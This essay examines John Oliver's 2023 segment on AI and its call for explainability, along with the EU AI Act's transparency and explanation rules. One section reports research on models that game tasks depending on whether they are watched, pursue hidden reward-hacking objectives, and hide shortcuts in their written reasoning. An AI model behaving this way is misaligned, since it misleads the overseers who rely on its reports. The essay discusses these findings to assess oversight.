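# John Oliver's 2023 segment on artificial intelligence and its case for regulation

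## What Oliver argued on 26 February 2023

John Oliver has presented *Last Week Tonight*, a weekly comedy programme on the American channel HBO, since 2014. Each episode spends most of its time on one researched story, often about a matter of law or business such as payday loans or net neutrality. The story on 26 February 2023 was artificial intelligence (AI). Oliver argued that its urgent dangers lay in systems already in use, which their own makers often could not explain, and that governments might have to force companies to let outsiders examine them. About 520,000 people in the United States saw the first broadcast.

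Oliver's segment was prompted by ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, the fastest growth of any consumer application until then. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times, then published a conversation in which the Bing chatbot generated text about wanting to be free and alive, loving him, and wanting him to leave his wife. Roose said he had lost sleep over it. Oliver played the clip, joked about it, and told viewers that a chatbot that produces statements about wanting to be alive is "just generating text".

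### The argument in order

Oliver began with uses of AI other than chatbots, according to an unofficial transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He said phones use AI to recognise faces and predict words, televisions use it to recommend programmes, and large employers use it to rank job applications. People stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, he said, so viewers had probably been living with it for years. He added that some of it might already be making decisions with a huge effect on their lives.

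He then distinguished narrow AI, which performs one task or a small set of related ones, from general AI, which would show intelligence across a range of mental tasks. He illustrated general AI with the talking computers of *Iron Man* and *Her*. He said that all AI then in use was narrow, and that scientists disagreed over whether general AI was at least a decade away or would never come.

What had made narrow AI so good was deep learning, and the rest of his case hangs on how that works. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. In deep learning the programmer builds a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. ("Deep" refers to the many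 layers.) At the far end comes an answer, perhaps the probability that a mole is cancerous. The weights start out random and the answers start out worthless. A training procedure then measures how far each answer lies from the desired one, a quantity called the loss, L. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight w changed a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

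new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After a great many steps the answers are good, and nobody has written a rule for producing them.

Oliver said such programs get minimal instruction and a lot of data and "essentially, teach themselves". That is fair shorthand, though people still choose the data and the goal. In his example, researchers had a deep learning program play the Atari game *Breakout*, in which a bat knocks a ball against a wall of bricks, and gave it only the goal of winning. After 100 games it could hit the ball and break bricks, and after 300 it played better than a human. By 500 it had learned to tunnel up one side and let the ball bounce along the top, destroying many bricks with a single hit.

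Oliver spent some time on AI's benefits. One research team had trained an algorithm on thousands of voice recordings to detect changes that can be an early sign of Parkinson's disease. Others had trained AI to predict the shapes of proteins, which helps in designing drugs and is very slow to do in a laboratory. He was fairly relaxed about jobs, and played a clip of an expert who expected lawyers who work with AI to replace lawyers who don't. He was more critical of image generators, which their makers had trained on artists' work taken from the internet. One artist had found private medical photographs of herself in a database that some of the makers had used.

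Oliver said that to deal with any of this, people would have to confront problems "baked into the way AI works". The most important, he said, was the black box problem, which is that nobody, including the engineers who built a system, can say in detail how it reached a given result. He compared AI to a factory making Slim Jims, an American dried-meat snack, because we know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between.

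The comparison is funny and a little misleading, because somebody at the factory knows the recipe. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network, but there may be billions of them, and hardly any stands for something a person would recognise as a reason. A system can therefore be opaque in two ways. A company can keep it secret from outsiders, and a law can end that. The company's own staff may also fail to understand it, and forcing the company to open its files won't fix that by itself. Oliver slid from one problem to the other when he came to his remedy.

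Before that, he described how AI systems go wrong. Chatbots "hallucinate", producing false statements in a confident tone. One wrote a biography when asked for an essay on a Belgian chemist who never existed. An image classifier had learned to associate rulers with skin cancer. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, and investigators found that the system had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Hiring tools had picked up the prejudices of past employers. Pedestrian-tracking software was less accurate for people with darker skin. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who appeared in the segment, attributed such gaps in accuracy to training data made up mostly of men and lighter-skinned people, which she calls "pale male data". MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini featured on Last Week Tonight* (2023) records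 her appearance.

Fixes could also cause new problems. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, within a day of its release because it was posting praise of Hitler. Later developers added filters to prevent such output, but Oliver cited a study that found filtering toxic language can also reduce a system's coverage of minority groups and their dialects.

These cases support his claim that the errors are hard to foresee, but they give weaker support to the claim that nobody can trace them. Investigators established that the Uber had a gap in its design, which better testing might have exposed. Buolamwini found bias without seeing inside a model, by comparing results for different groups of people, as a bias audit does, and looking at who was in the training data. Outsiders could therefore detect some of the worst failures in the segment without knowing how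 the systems worked internally.

Oliver spent about two minutes on remedies, arguing that AI should be explainable so that people can understand "exactly how and why" it produced an answer. He said companies would probably resist scrutiny and "we may need to force them". He played a clip of an attorney who saw no more reason to trust firms to regulate themselves on AI than on pollution, and who believed much hiring software already broke the law in ways nobody could prove. Oliver pointed to the European Union as a model, which was drafting rules that would sort uses of AI by risk and set strict requirements for the riskiest before they could be sold. He said this seemed "a good start" toward at least some of what he had described.

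Oliver never used the name "AI Act", though the European Commission had published a draft of the law almost two years before. He named no American bill or agency, so viewers would not have learned whether anyone in Washington was working on the problem. He also did not say who would do the inspecting or what a company would have to hand over.

### Whether present dangers should come first

Early in the segment, Oliver said that some people had "already jumped" to worrying about an AI apocalypse, but that there were "more immediate dangers". He set the apocalypse aside because, he said, general AI was distant or doubtful and existing systems were not self-aware.

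Neither ground is strong against the people he had in mind. They worry about a capable machine, conscious or not, that pursues a goal its makers specified badly. The *Breakout* tunnel is a harmless example of a program reaching its goal by a route nobody planned. Distance in time is also a weak objection if the harm would be very large and the precautions take years to work out. Oliver had himself reminded viewers that nobody launched Instagram expecting it to damage teenage girls' self-esteem. His point that unintended consequences are hard to anticipate is an argument for looking further ahead.

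Within a month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a famous open letter making the opposing case. The letter, released in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked whether humanity should build minds that might outnumber and replace it, and warned of a race toward systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They drew a much larger conclusion than Oliver from his black box problem, arguing that if nobody can say why a system does what it does, nobody should build a stronger one until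 they can. No major laboratory paused, but in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four researchers responded to the letter within days, objecting that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the products can do and hides who is responsible. In their view, the harms come from what people and companies do now, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the public with synthetic text and images. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for the results. Oliver's position in the segment was similar, though he was more generous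 about the technology.

Much of the dispute is about whether attention to extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms, such as a biased program rejecting a job applicant. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported from survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. The study doesn't settle the question, because legislators' time may be more limited than the public's capacity for worry. But the two camps' demands overlap more than their tone suggests. The pause letter also called for independent audits, liability for harm and systems that people can interpret. Oliver was right that biased and badly tested software deserved action in 2023, but he gave no good reason to treat extinction risk as a distraction.

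### "Narrow" and "stupid" in late 2026

The claim that all AI in use was narrow did not fit ChatGPT well, even at the time of the broadcast. Oliver's clips showed it writing news copy, school essays and a rap about cats, and he mentioned university officials who had used it to write a message of condolence after a shooting. Counting all of this as one task, producing text, would make much of office work a single task too.

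By December 2026 the claim fails on Oliver's own definition of general AI, which was intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks. A leading model can hold a conversation, complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do research mathematics. People still argue over whether to call such systems general AI, mostly because they mean different things by the term.

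Oliver's best line was that AI's problem "right now" was that it was stupid in ways people can't always predict, not that it was smart. His point about stupidity has held up better than his point about smartness. The leading models still get questions wrong now and then that people find easy, less often than in 2023, but people now trust them with far more. It is no longer reassuring to say that smartness isn't the problem, because a program that finds flaws in other people's software is dangerous when it does this well.

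### Reception, and what Oliver asked for later

In the trade press, Design News' *John Oliver Nails It on AI* praised the programme's research and said that, for a non-technical broadcast, it got the subject right, "even the scary parts". Analytics India Magazine objected that the black box claim "isn't entirely true", and pointed to researchers at a laboratory for explainable AI in medicine who had worked on how neural networks reach their results.

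Grieve-Smith liked the segment and, in *The supposed successes of AI*, agreed with its criticism of chatbots and image generators, but objected that Oliver treated older machine learning as uncontroversial. Grieve-Smith had built an early system for translating English into American Sign Language, and turns off autocorrect on every new device. The essay describes a New York City telephone line that would not connect a caller on a noisy subway car to a person until its speech recogniser had failed, and automatic conference captions so inaccurate that a deaf person relying on them would miss much of the talk. Grieve-Smith concludes that a human should check the output where accuracy matters, and that nobody should have to use such tools.

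This description fits Oliver's opening list, where face recognition and predictive text appear as conveniences that viewers had stopped noticing. It is not quite fair to the whole segment, because Oliver also harshly criticized the hiring tools, the Uber and the skin-cancer classifier, which all used older machine learning.

No published evidence shows that the 2023 segment affected any law or policy. Oliver didn't ask his audience to do anything. In 2014, by contrast, he sent viewers to the Federal Communications Commission's website to comment on net neutrality, and a great many went.

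Oliver returned to AI with more modest hopes on 22 June 2025, in a segment on "AI slop", the cheaply made generated images and videos that fill social media feeds. In the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *AI Slop* (2025), he complains that Meta, the owner of Facebook, required labels on realistic AI video and audio but not on still images. Viewers could block the accounts that post slop, but beyond that he had no "big fix" to offer and asked for no law. Instead, he commissioned Michael Jones, a chainsaw sculptor whose work slop-makers had copied, to carve a muscular cabbage man from one of their videos. TheWrap's *John Oliver Commissions Real Artist to Carve AI Slop Image* recounts that he brought Jones into the studio to stand beside the carving.

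Oliver was angrier in his segment on chatbots of 26 April 2026. He described teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and said companies had "rushed to market" with little thought for the consequences. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that society would have to work out new guardrails. Landymore's *John Oliver Just Took the AI Industry Behind a Shed* quotes Oliver's answer, which was that Altman had built the dangerous thing and it was apparently up to everyone else to make it safe. According to The A.V. Club's *John Oliver unloads on the companies peddling AI chatbots*, Oliver took companies' promises of improvements as an admission that the products had not been ready for release. This is close to the principle he had liked in the European draft, that risky systems should meet their duties before they go on sale.

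The remedies he wanted are less certain. Creative Collaboration's *John Oliver takes a disturbing deep dive into AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he advised parents to ask their children which chatbots they use, and people prone to mental illness to treat the apps with "extreme caution". Only Particle.news' *John Oliver Warns AI Chatbots Are Harming Users, Urges Accountability*, a news aggregator's summary, reports him saying that real enforcement may mean making it easier to sue companies for negligence, although The A.V. Club also mentions such suits as a possible outcome.

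A critic at Techdirt (2026) read Oliver as calling for government action and greater liability, and thought both would backfire. A company that fears a lawsuit over every suicide may have its chatbot refuse to discuss despair, or recite a hotline number that some users find alienating. The critic also faulted Oliver for citing a study in which one in eight young people used chatbots for mental health support while omitting that over 90 per cent of those users found it helpful. That figure measures how users felt, and gives little information about the rare conversations that end in a death. The point about incentives is stronger, since a company can cut its legal risk by offering less help to people who have nobody else to talk to.

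## Whether AI systems can be made to explain themselves

Oliver wanted people to understand "exactly how and why" an AI system came up with an answer. The case for this is clearest from the viewpoint of the people affected. In the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, he mentions an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and another company's tool whose two best signs of a good employee were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. A woman rejected by a tool like Amazon's would have a very good complaint if she knew why, but hardly any if she was told only that she had been rejected. The same is true of a patient whose cancer a program missed. Courts and appeal panels test the reasons for a decision, so people who can't find out those reasons usually lose.

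"Explain" can mean several things, and Oliver didn't say which he wanted. A company might disclose what data it used, how it designed the system and how the system did in tests. It might give a reason for one decision, such as that a loan applicant's income was too low. Or it might show what the parts of the model compute and how they combine to produce the answer.

A law can already require companies to disclose documents about their AI systems, because they either have the documents or can write them. It can also require them to give reasons for individual decisions, within limits. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer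 to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result. No law can compel a full account of a large network's internals, because nobody has one. At most, a law can require the company to let outsiders examine the network.

### The classifier that treated rulers as malignant

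Oliver illustrated the black box problem with a program that took rulers for a sign of skin cancer. Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford published the classifier in *Nature* in 2017. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports that they took a network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday pictures into 1,000 categories and retrained it on 129,450 images of skin lesions. Oliver's figure of 130,000 is a fair rounding, but he was wrong to say that the images showed diseased and healthy skin. They showed benign and malignant lesions.

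That slip matters a little because the fault comes from which lesions doctors measure. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them. Pictures with rulers were therefore more likely to show cancer, and the program became more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it.

*Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a rough count for another collection of skin images, in which some kind of ruler appeared in 13 per cent of the cancerous pictures and 5 per cent of the benign ones. A ruler therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 13/5, or 2.6. If one lesion in ten is cancerous, a ruler in the picture raises the odds from 1:9 to 2.6:9, and the probability from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. A network in training will learn to use a clue like that as readily as a ragged border, and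 the networks in that study did use it.

Novoa didn't say how the team first noticed the Stanford fault, so we don't know whether anyone found it by explaining the model. His account of the cause covers the photographs and the habits of the people who took them, but not the inside of the network. Oliver told viewers that tracing an error often means examining the information a program was fed. His example is good evidence for making companies disclose their data, but rather weak evidence that anyone must understand the network.

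Others have found similar faults by testing alone. Winkler, Sies and colleagues took a skin classifier already approved for sale and showed it images of the same 130 lesions with and without scale bars, which they added digitally in six designs. Without a bar, the program correctly cleared 87.9 per cent of the harmless moles. With four of the designs, that figure fell to between 43.9 per cent and zero, where zero means it flagged every harmless mole as a melanoma. Its success at catching real melanomas did not change significantly. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained a model on images from which they had removed all information about the lesion. It still scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, so the rest of the picture must have contained clues to the diagnosis.

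Explanation methods have also revealed such faults. The usual method is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study of X-rays in which a radiologist inspected 500 heatmaps and found that in 89 per cent of them the networks had relied on the text labels that technicians put on the film. When the researchers covered the labels, the emphasis moved back to bones and other anatomy in 91 per cent of the heatmaps, and accuracy rose slightly. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) used heatmaps to show that one skin classifier, 99.6 per cent confident in a wrong answer, had relied on the dark corners of the photograph. The paper warns that checking heatmaps by eye will probably become impractical for large sets of images.

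The ruler problem persists even though researchers know about it. *CAMEO* (2026) lists embedded rulers among the false clues that recur in skin-image collections, along with the tone of the surrounding skin and the dark ring that some cameras leave.

### Why Bing professed love

No explanation as clear exists for the Bing chatbot's declaration of love to Kevin Roose. "I asked Microsoft, and they didn't know either," Roose said in the segment. The declaration probably came about because the program produced plausible continuations of a conversation, Roose had spent much of a long evening steering this one toward hidden desires, and the internet is full of stories about machines that fall in love. That doesn't explain why this conversation took that turn when countless others did not, and there was no feature like the ruler that anyone could count.

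Within days of Roose's article, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns. The limit was crude, and the company soon loosened it, but it shows that a company can restrain a system's behaviour without being able to explain it.

Requiring Microsoft to disclose what it knew would not have answered Roose's question, because the company did not know the answer either. A law requiring an explanation would have led to either a ban on the product or a document full of guesses.

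Regulators seldom wait until they understand how something works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades on the evidence that it works, while researchers still argue about how. Winkler and colleagues needed only pictures and answers for their test, and a bias audit needs only results for different groups. I think test results are enough for most of what a regulator has to decide, such as whether a product is fit for sale. They are less useful to the rejected applicant, since a test of ten thousand cases can show that a tool is biased without showing that bias was the reason she was rejected. Testers also find only the faults they think to look for, while a heatmap can suggest one that nobody had thought of.

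Researchers have since become better at investigating odd behaviour by experiment. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 study, examines why models follow the literal terms of a task but miss its purpose. This could come from a crude habit or from a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. In one Chinese model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, the behaviour depended on cues about whether anyone was overseeing the work, how capable the grader was and whether partial success earned points, which rules out a simple habit. Roose wanted this sort of answer, but Microsoft didn't have the methods to provide it in 2023.

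### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, is one of the best-known examples. A single number inside a network usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more legible network to imitate parts of the first. Many of the second network's units stood for something recognisable, and the researchers traced how these units affected one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas became active before it produced "Austin". Replacing the Texas units with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which showed that the Texas step had helped produce the original answer.

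"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a 2025 paper from Anthropic, estimates that its method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. AI systems are therefore no longer completely opaque, but an accident investigator could not count on getting an answer.

A second Anthropic experiment from the same month bears more directly on Oliver's wish to force companies to open up. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in training, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only put questions to the model. This suggests that access helps outsiders find such problems, though four teams is a small sample and the successful teams relied partly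 on searching the training data.

An explanation tool can itself be wrong, so researchers have begun to test the tools on faults they have planted. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses a public collection of 25,331 skin images. Its authors pasted an artificial microscope mark into a growing share of one class's pictures and trained ten models that relied on the mark to different degrees. A good tool should report a stronger shortcut where they had planted a stronger one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) checks a suspicion by direct experiment. Dermatologists sometimes mark worrying skin with a pen, so the researchers added four purple dots to each of a set of synthetic skin images and measured

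Δ = average log P(malignant) with dots − average log P(malignant) without dots

If Δ is above zero, the dots alone have made the model more likely to diagnose cancer. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can run this test, which makes it practical for a regulator to request.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not match the computation that produced the answer, so it does not necessarily provide the kind of explanation Oliver called for. Lindsey and colleagues had a model add 36 and 59 and found that it ran two processes in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

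Later in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in about 39 per cent.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analysed an existing training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to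 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall.

This was a small run that wasn't used in any product, and even at the end the model's written reasoning included nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so such reasoning is still well worth reading. But the result should worry anyone drafting the kind of law Oliver wants. If regulators punished companies whenever a model's stated reasons looked bad, companies would have a motive to train the model to give reasons that look good, which could make those reasons less true.

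Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 replication with openly available models, used a common training setting that penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point. With this setting, models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the task honestly. Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

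### What Articles 13 and 86 require

The European draft that Oliver praised required much less than he asked for. Article 13 of the Commission's 2021 version required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output". A "user" was the organisation using the system, such as an employer or hospital. The provider would comply largely by supplying instructions that stated how accurate the system was and where it was likely to fail. A company can do this without understanding its network, and a hospital that knew about the scale bars could interpret a melanoma warning much better than one that didn't. Article 13 gave the job applicant nothing, and neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's 2022 version gave her a right to an explanation.

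The European Parliament proposed a right to an explanation in June 2023, after Oliver's broadcast, and it became Article 86 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, such as an employer or a bank, must provide these but may know very little about how the software works. An employer could perhaps comply by telling a rejected applicant that the software scored applicants on experience and that she fell below the cut-off. The courts will have to settle whether she can also ask why it scored her experience so low.

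The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, but did not propose changing the date for Article 86.

Article 86 also covers only listed uses, such as hiring and credit. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different provision, so a patient misdiagnosed by a ruler-reading classifier could not invoke Article 86. She would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on compensation for defective products. European Union legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that its documentation and record-keeping requirements should make such existing remedies more effective. A record of what the maker tested would probably help her more than an explanation of the network's inner workings.

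## Whether the EU's draft law was a good start

European legislators were still arguing over the AI Act in the week that Oliver praised it. An EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the elected Parliament each agree a position, then negotiate a common text. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Talks would start once the Parliament had a position too, according to *Council of EU* (2022), a Council press release.

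The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position on the draft law. Its committees expected to vote in the first quarter of 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), but they were still negotiating when ChatGPT made part of the draft look out of date. In February 2023, the two members in charge, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, proposed a new high-risk category for AI-generated text that readers could mistake for a person's work. The category would have excluded text that a human had reviewed and for which someone took legal responsibility.

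Two official versions therefore existed when Oliver spoke, and they differed a good deal over general-purpose AI, the technology that had prompted his segment.

### How the draft sorted uses of AI

The EU's draft law banned the riskiest uses of AI, though Oliver told viewers it would set strict requirements for them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal describes bans on systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people, in ways likely to harm them. The draft also barred public authorities from scoring citizens on their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it, and barred police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime. The Council extended the ban on social scoring to companies.

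A system could fall into the next class, high-risk, in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needed an independent check before sale, as many medical devices do. Or it could serve a purpose on a list that included hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and assessing asylum claims. The classification depended on the purpose the provider intended rather than how sophisticated the software was, so a crude program for ranking job applicants was high-risk while a far more capable chatbot with no particular purpose was not.

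The draft required only disclosure for a few other systems. A chatbot's provider had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, unless that was obvious, and anyone using a deepfake professionally had to label it. The draft placed no new duties on all other uses, presumably including most of the phone and television features in Oliver's opening list, although companies could sign up to voluntary codes.

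### What a provider had to do before selling

Under the European Commission's text, a company with a program that ranks CVs would first have to identify the risks the program posed, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It would also have to check its training data for bias and gaps, and make sure the data represented the people employers would use the program on. This addresses Buolamwini's complaint about "pale male data" quite directly. The Commission also wanted the data to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any real dataset is. The Act as passed requires this only "to the best extent possible".

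The company would then write technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping, and supply the Article 13 instructions, including figures on how the program performed for the groups it would be used on. A person would have to be able to overrule the program. Once the company was satisfied that it had met these requirements, it would sign a declaration, attach the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and enter the program in a public database.

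Under the draft law, companies selling AI for hiring, credit and the other listed purposes would mostly have assessed their own systems before sale, with no outside check. The exceptions were systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, which an independent body had to examine, and products such as medical devices, which kept their existing outside checks. The Commission's reason for relying on self-assessment was that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up. In its consultation, more than half of respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had also favoured self-assessment before sale and enforcement afterwards.

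Enforcement was the part of the draft closest to Oliver's "we may need to force them". National authorities could demand a provider's documents and training data and, where necessary, its source code. The maximum fine for most breaches was €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so a company with a turnover of €5 billion risked €200 million. The limit rose to €30 million or 6 per cent for banned practices and breaches of the rules on data. These powers were strong, but the Commission expected each country to need only one to 25 full-time staff to supervise the law, depending on what it already had. A country with one inspector could review little of the source code it had the right to demand.

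### The draft against the uses Oliver worried about

Oliver said the European rules would address "at least some of what we've discussed". The table shows how both official versions of the rules apply to six uses of AI.

| Use | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening | High-risk; the provider checks itself | High-risk, unless the output is "purely accessory" to the decision |
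| Medical diagnosis | High-risk if the device already needs an outside check | Same |
| Self-driving cars | Left to vehicle law | Same |
| ChatGPT | Users must know it is a machine | Same, plus some high-risk duties to be set later |
| Deepfakes | Professional users must label them | Private users must label them too |
| Artists' work used for training | No rule | No rule |

CV screening fits the draft law's high-risk category best. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI* lists "CV-sorting software" among the Commission's examples of high-risk AI. The Commission gave much the same reason as Oliver, that such tools can repeat old patterns of discrimination. The Council of the EU's exception might have let employers avoid the rules by arguing that a ranking merely assists the recruiter, who makes the decision. But if a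 thousand people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 20 files, the program has rejected the other 980.

The draft law would have required an outside check of a skin-cancer classifier before sale. This is better protection than the job applicant got, but it is no guarantee, because Winkler and colleagues found that scale bars caused errors in a classifier already approved for sale.

The draft would have done almost nothing about the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own safety laws, and the Commission only promised to take the draft's high-risk requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those laws. This approach is defensible, since EU law already required manufacturers to get a vehicle model approved before selling it, but viewers would not have guessed from the segment that the draft worked this way.

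The two versions treated chatbots differently. Under the Commission's text, OpenAI's main duty would have been to make sure people knew ChatGPT was a machine. That duty would not have covered a chatbot that invents a Belgian chemist or declares its love to a reporter. The Council added a section on general-purpose AI, under which some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses. It left how they would apply to be settled in an implementing act, a detailed measure drawn up after the law itself. A provider could also avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

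Neither version of the draft law would have helped the artists. The rules on training data applied to high-risk systems and concerned quality and bias, so a company could have complied while using artists' pictures without their permission.

Oliver claimed only that the draft was a good start, and that claim holds up despite these objections. The draft directly addressed hiring and diagnosis, two of his most serious examples. It dealt least with chatbots and image generators, which took up much of his segment. It also exempted high-risk systems already on sale before the law took effect, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. This gap mattered because Oliver's main theme was the danger of systems already in use.

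### What the critics wanted instead

Merav Ozair, an academic who works on financial technology, replied to Oliver that rules should address particular uses and sectors. The argument for this is that a regulator who knows cars can ask for evidence about braking distances, while a law that covers both cars and CVs has to use vague terms such as "appropriate" accuracy. The Commission had considered a sector-by-sector approach but chose a single law. It feared that differing rules would make AI products harder to sell across borders and leave people less protected in some countries than in others.

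The two sides were closer than they sound. The draft already sorted AI by use, left cars to vehicle regulators and had medical-device inspectors check medical AI. They still disagreed about whether a common set of duties should apply across sectors. Hiring is a good argument for the Commission's position, because no inspector routinely checks recruitment software the way inspectors check brakes. General-purpose AI is harder to regulate under Ozair's approach. An employment rule can bind a company that uses a chatbot to sort CVs, but the company has no access to the chatbot's training data and may be unable to find out why the results are skewed.

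In 2022 several industry groups, including BSA, a software association to which Microsoft belongs, argued that covering general-purpose AI would break the risk-based logic of the EU's draft law. They said that risk comes from use, and that the maker of a model that can draft emails, translate menus or rank job applicants can't know which of these a customer will choose. They wanted the duties to fall on the customer, who does know. OpenAI made a similar point to EU officials that year, saying that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself but could be put to high-risk uses.

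The argument is sound on the choice of use but weaker on the duties, because only the model's maker can perform several of them. A small recruitment firm that rents access to a model cannot examine its training data for bias or document how it was built. If the law puts the whole burden on the firm, the firm will either ignore the law or give up on the product, and the maker will have no duty to share the information it holds.

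Legal scholars worried more about who would check compliance. In a 2021 analysis of the Commission's draft, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that it left much to technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to have complied with the law. Private standards bodies write these standards, and company engineers do much of the work. So a little-known committee might decide how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. Veale and Borgesius also objected that people harmed by a system had no right to complain to the authorities. The Council added such a right the following year.

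Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, who studied biased hiring software, had found that European law already prohibited much of the discrimination such tools cause. But enforcement in Britain was very limited because applicants could not see what had happened to them. She recommended that employers publish edited versions of the risk assessments that data protection law requires, and she was sceptical of self-assessment as a protection for workers. The draft's public database partly met her concern, because providers would have had to post their instructions there, including figures on how a tool performed for different groups. But those figures would come from the provider, which has an interest in choosing a flattering test.

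### From draft to Act

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wrote duties for the makers of large models directly into the law rather than waiting for an implementing act on general-purpose AI. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Parliament dropped the February idea of making AI-generated text high-risk. A milder version remains in the final Act, which requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text that a human has reviewed and someone takes responsibility for is exempt, as Benifei and Tudorache had suggested.

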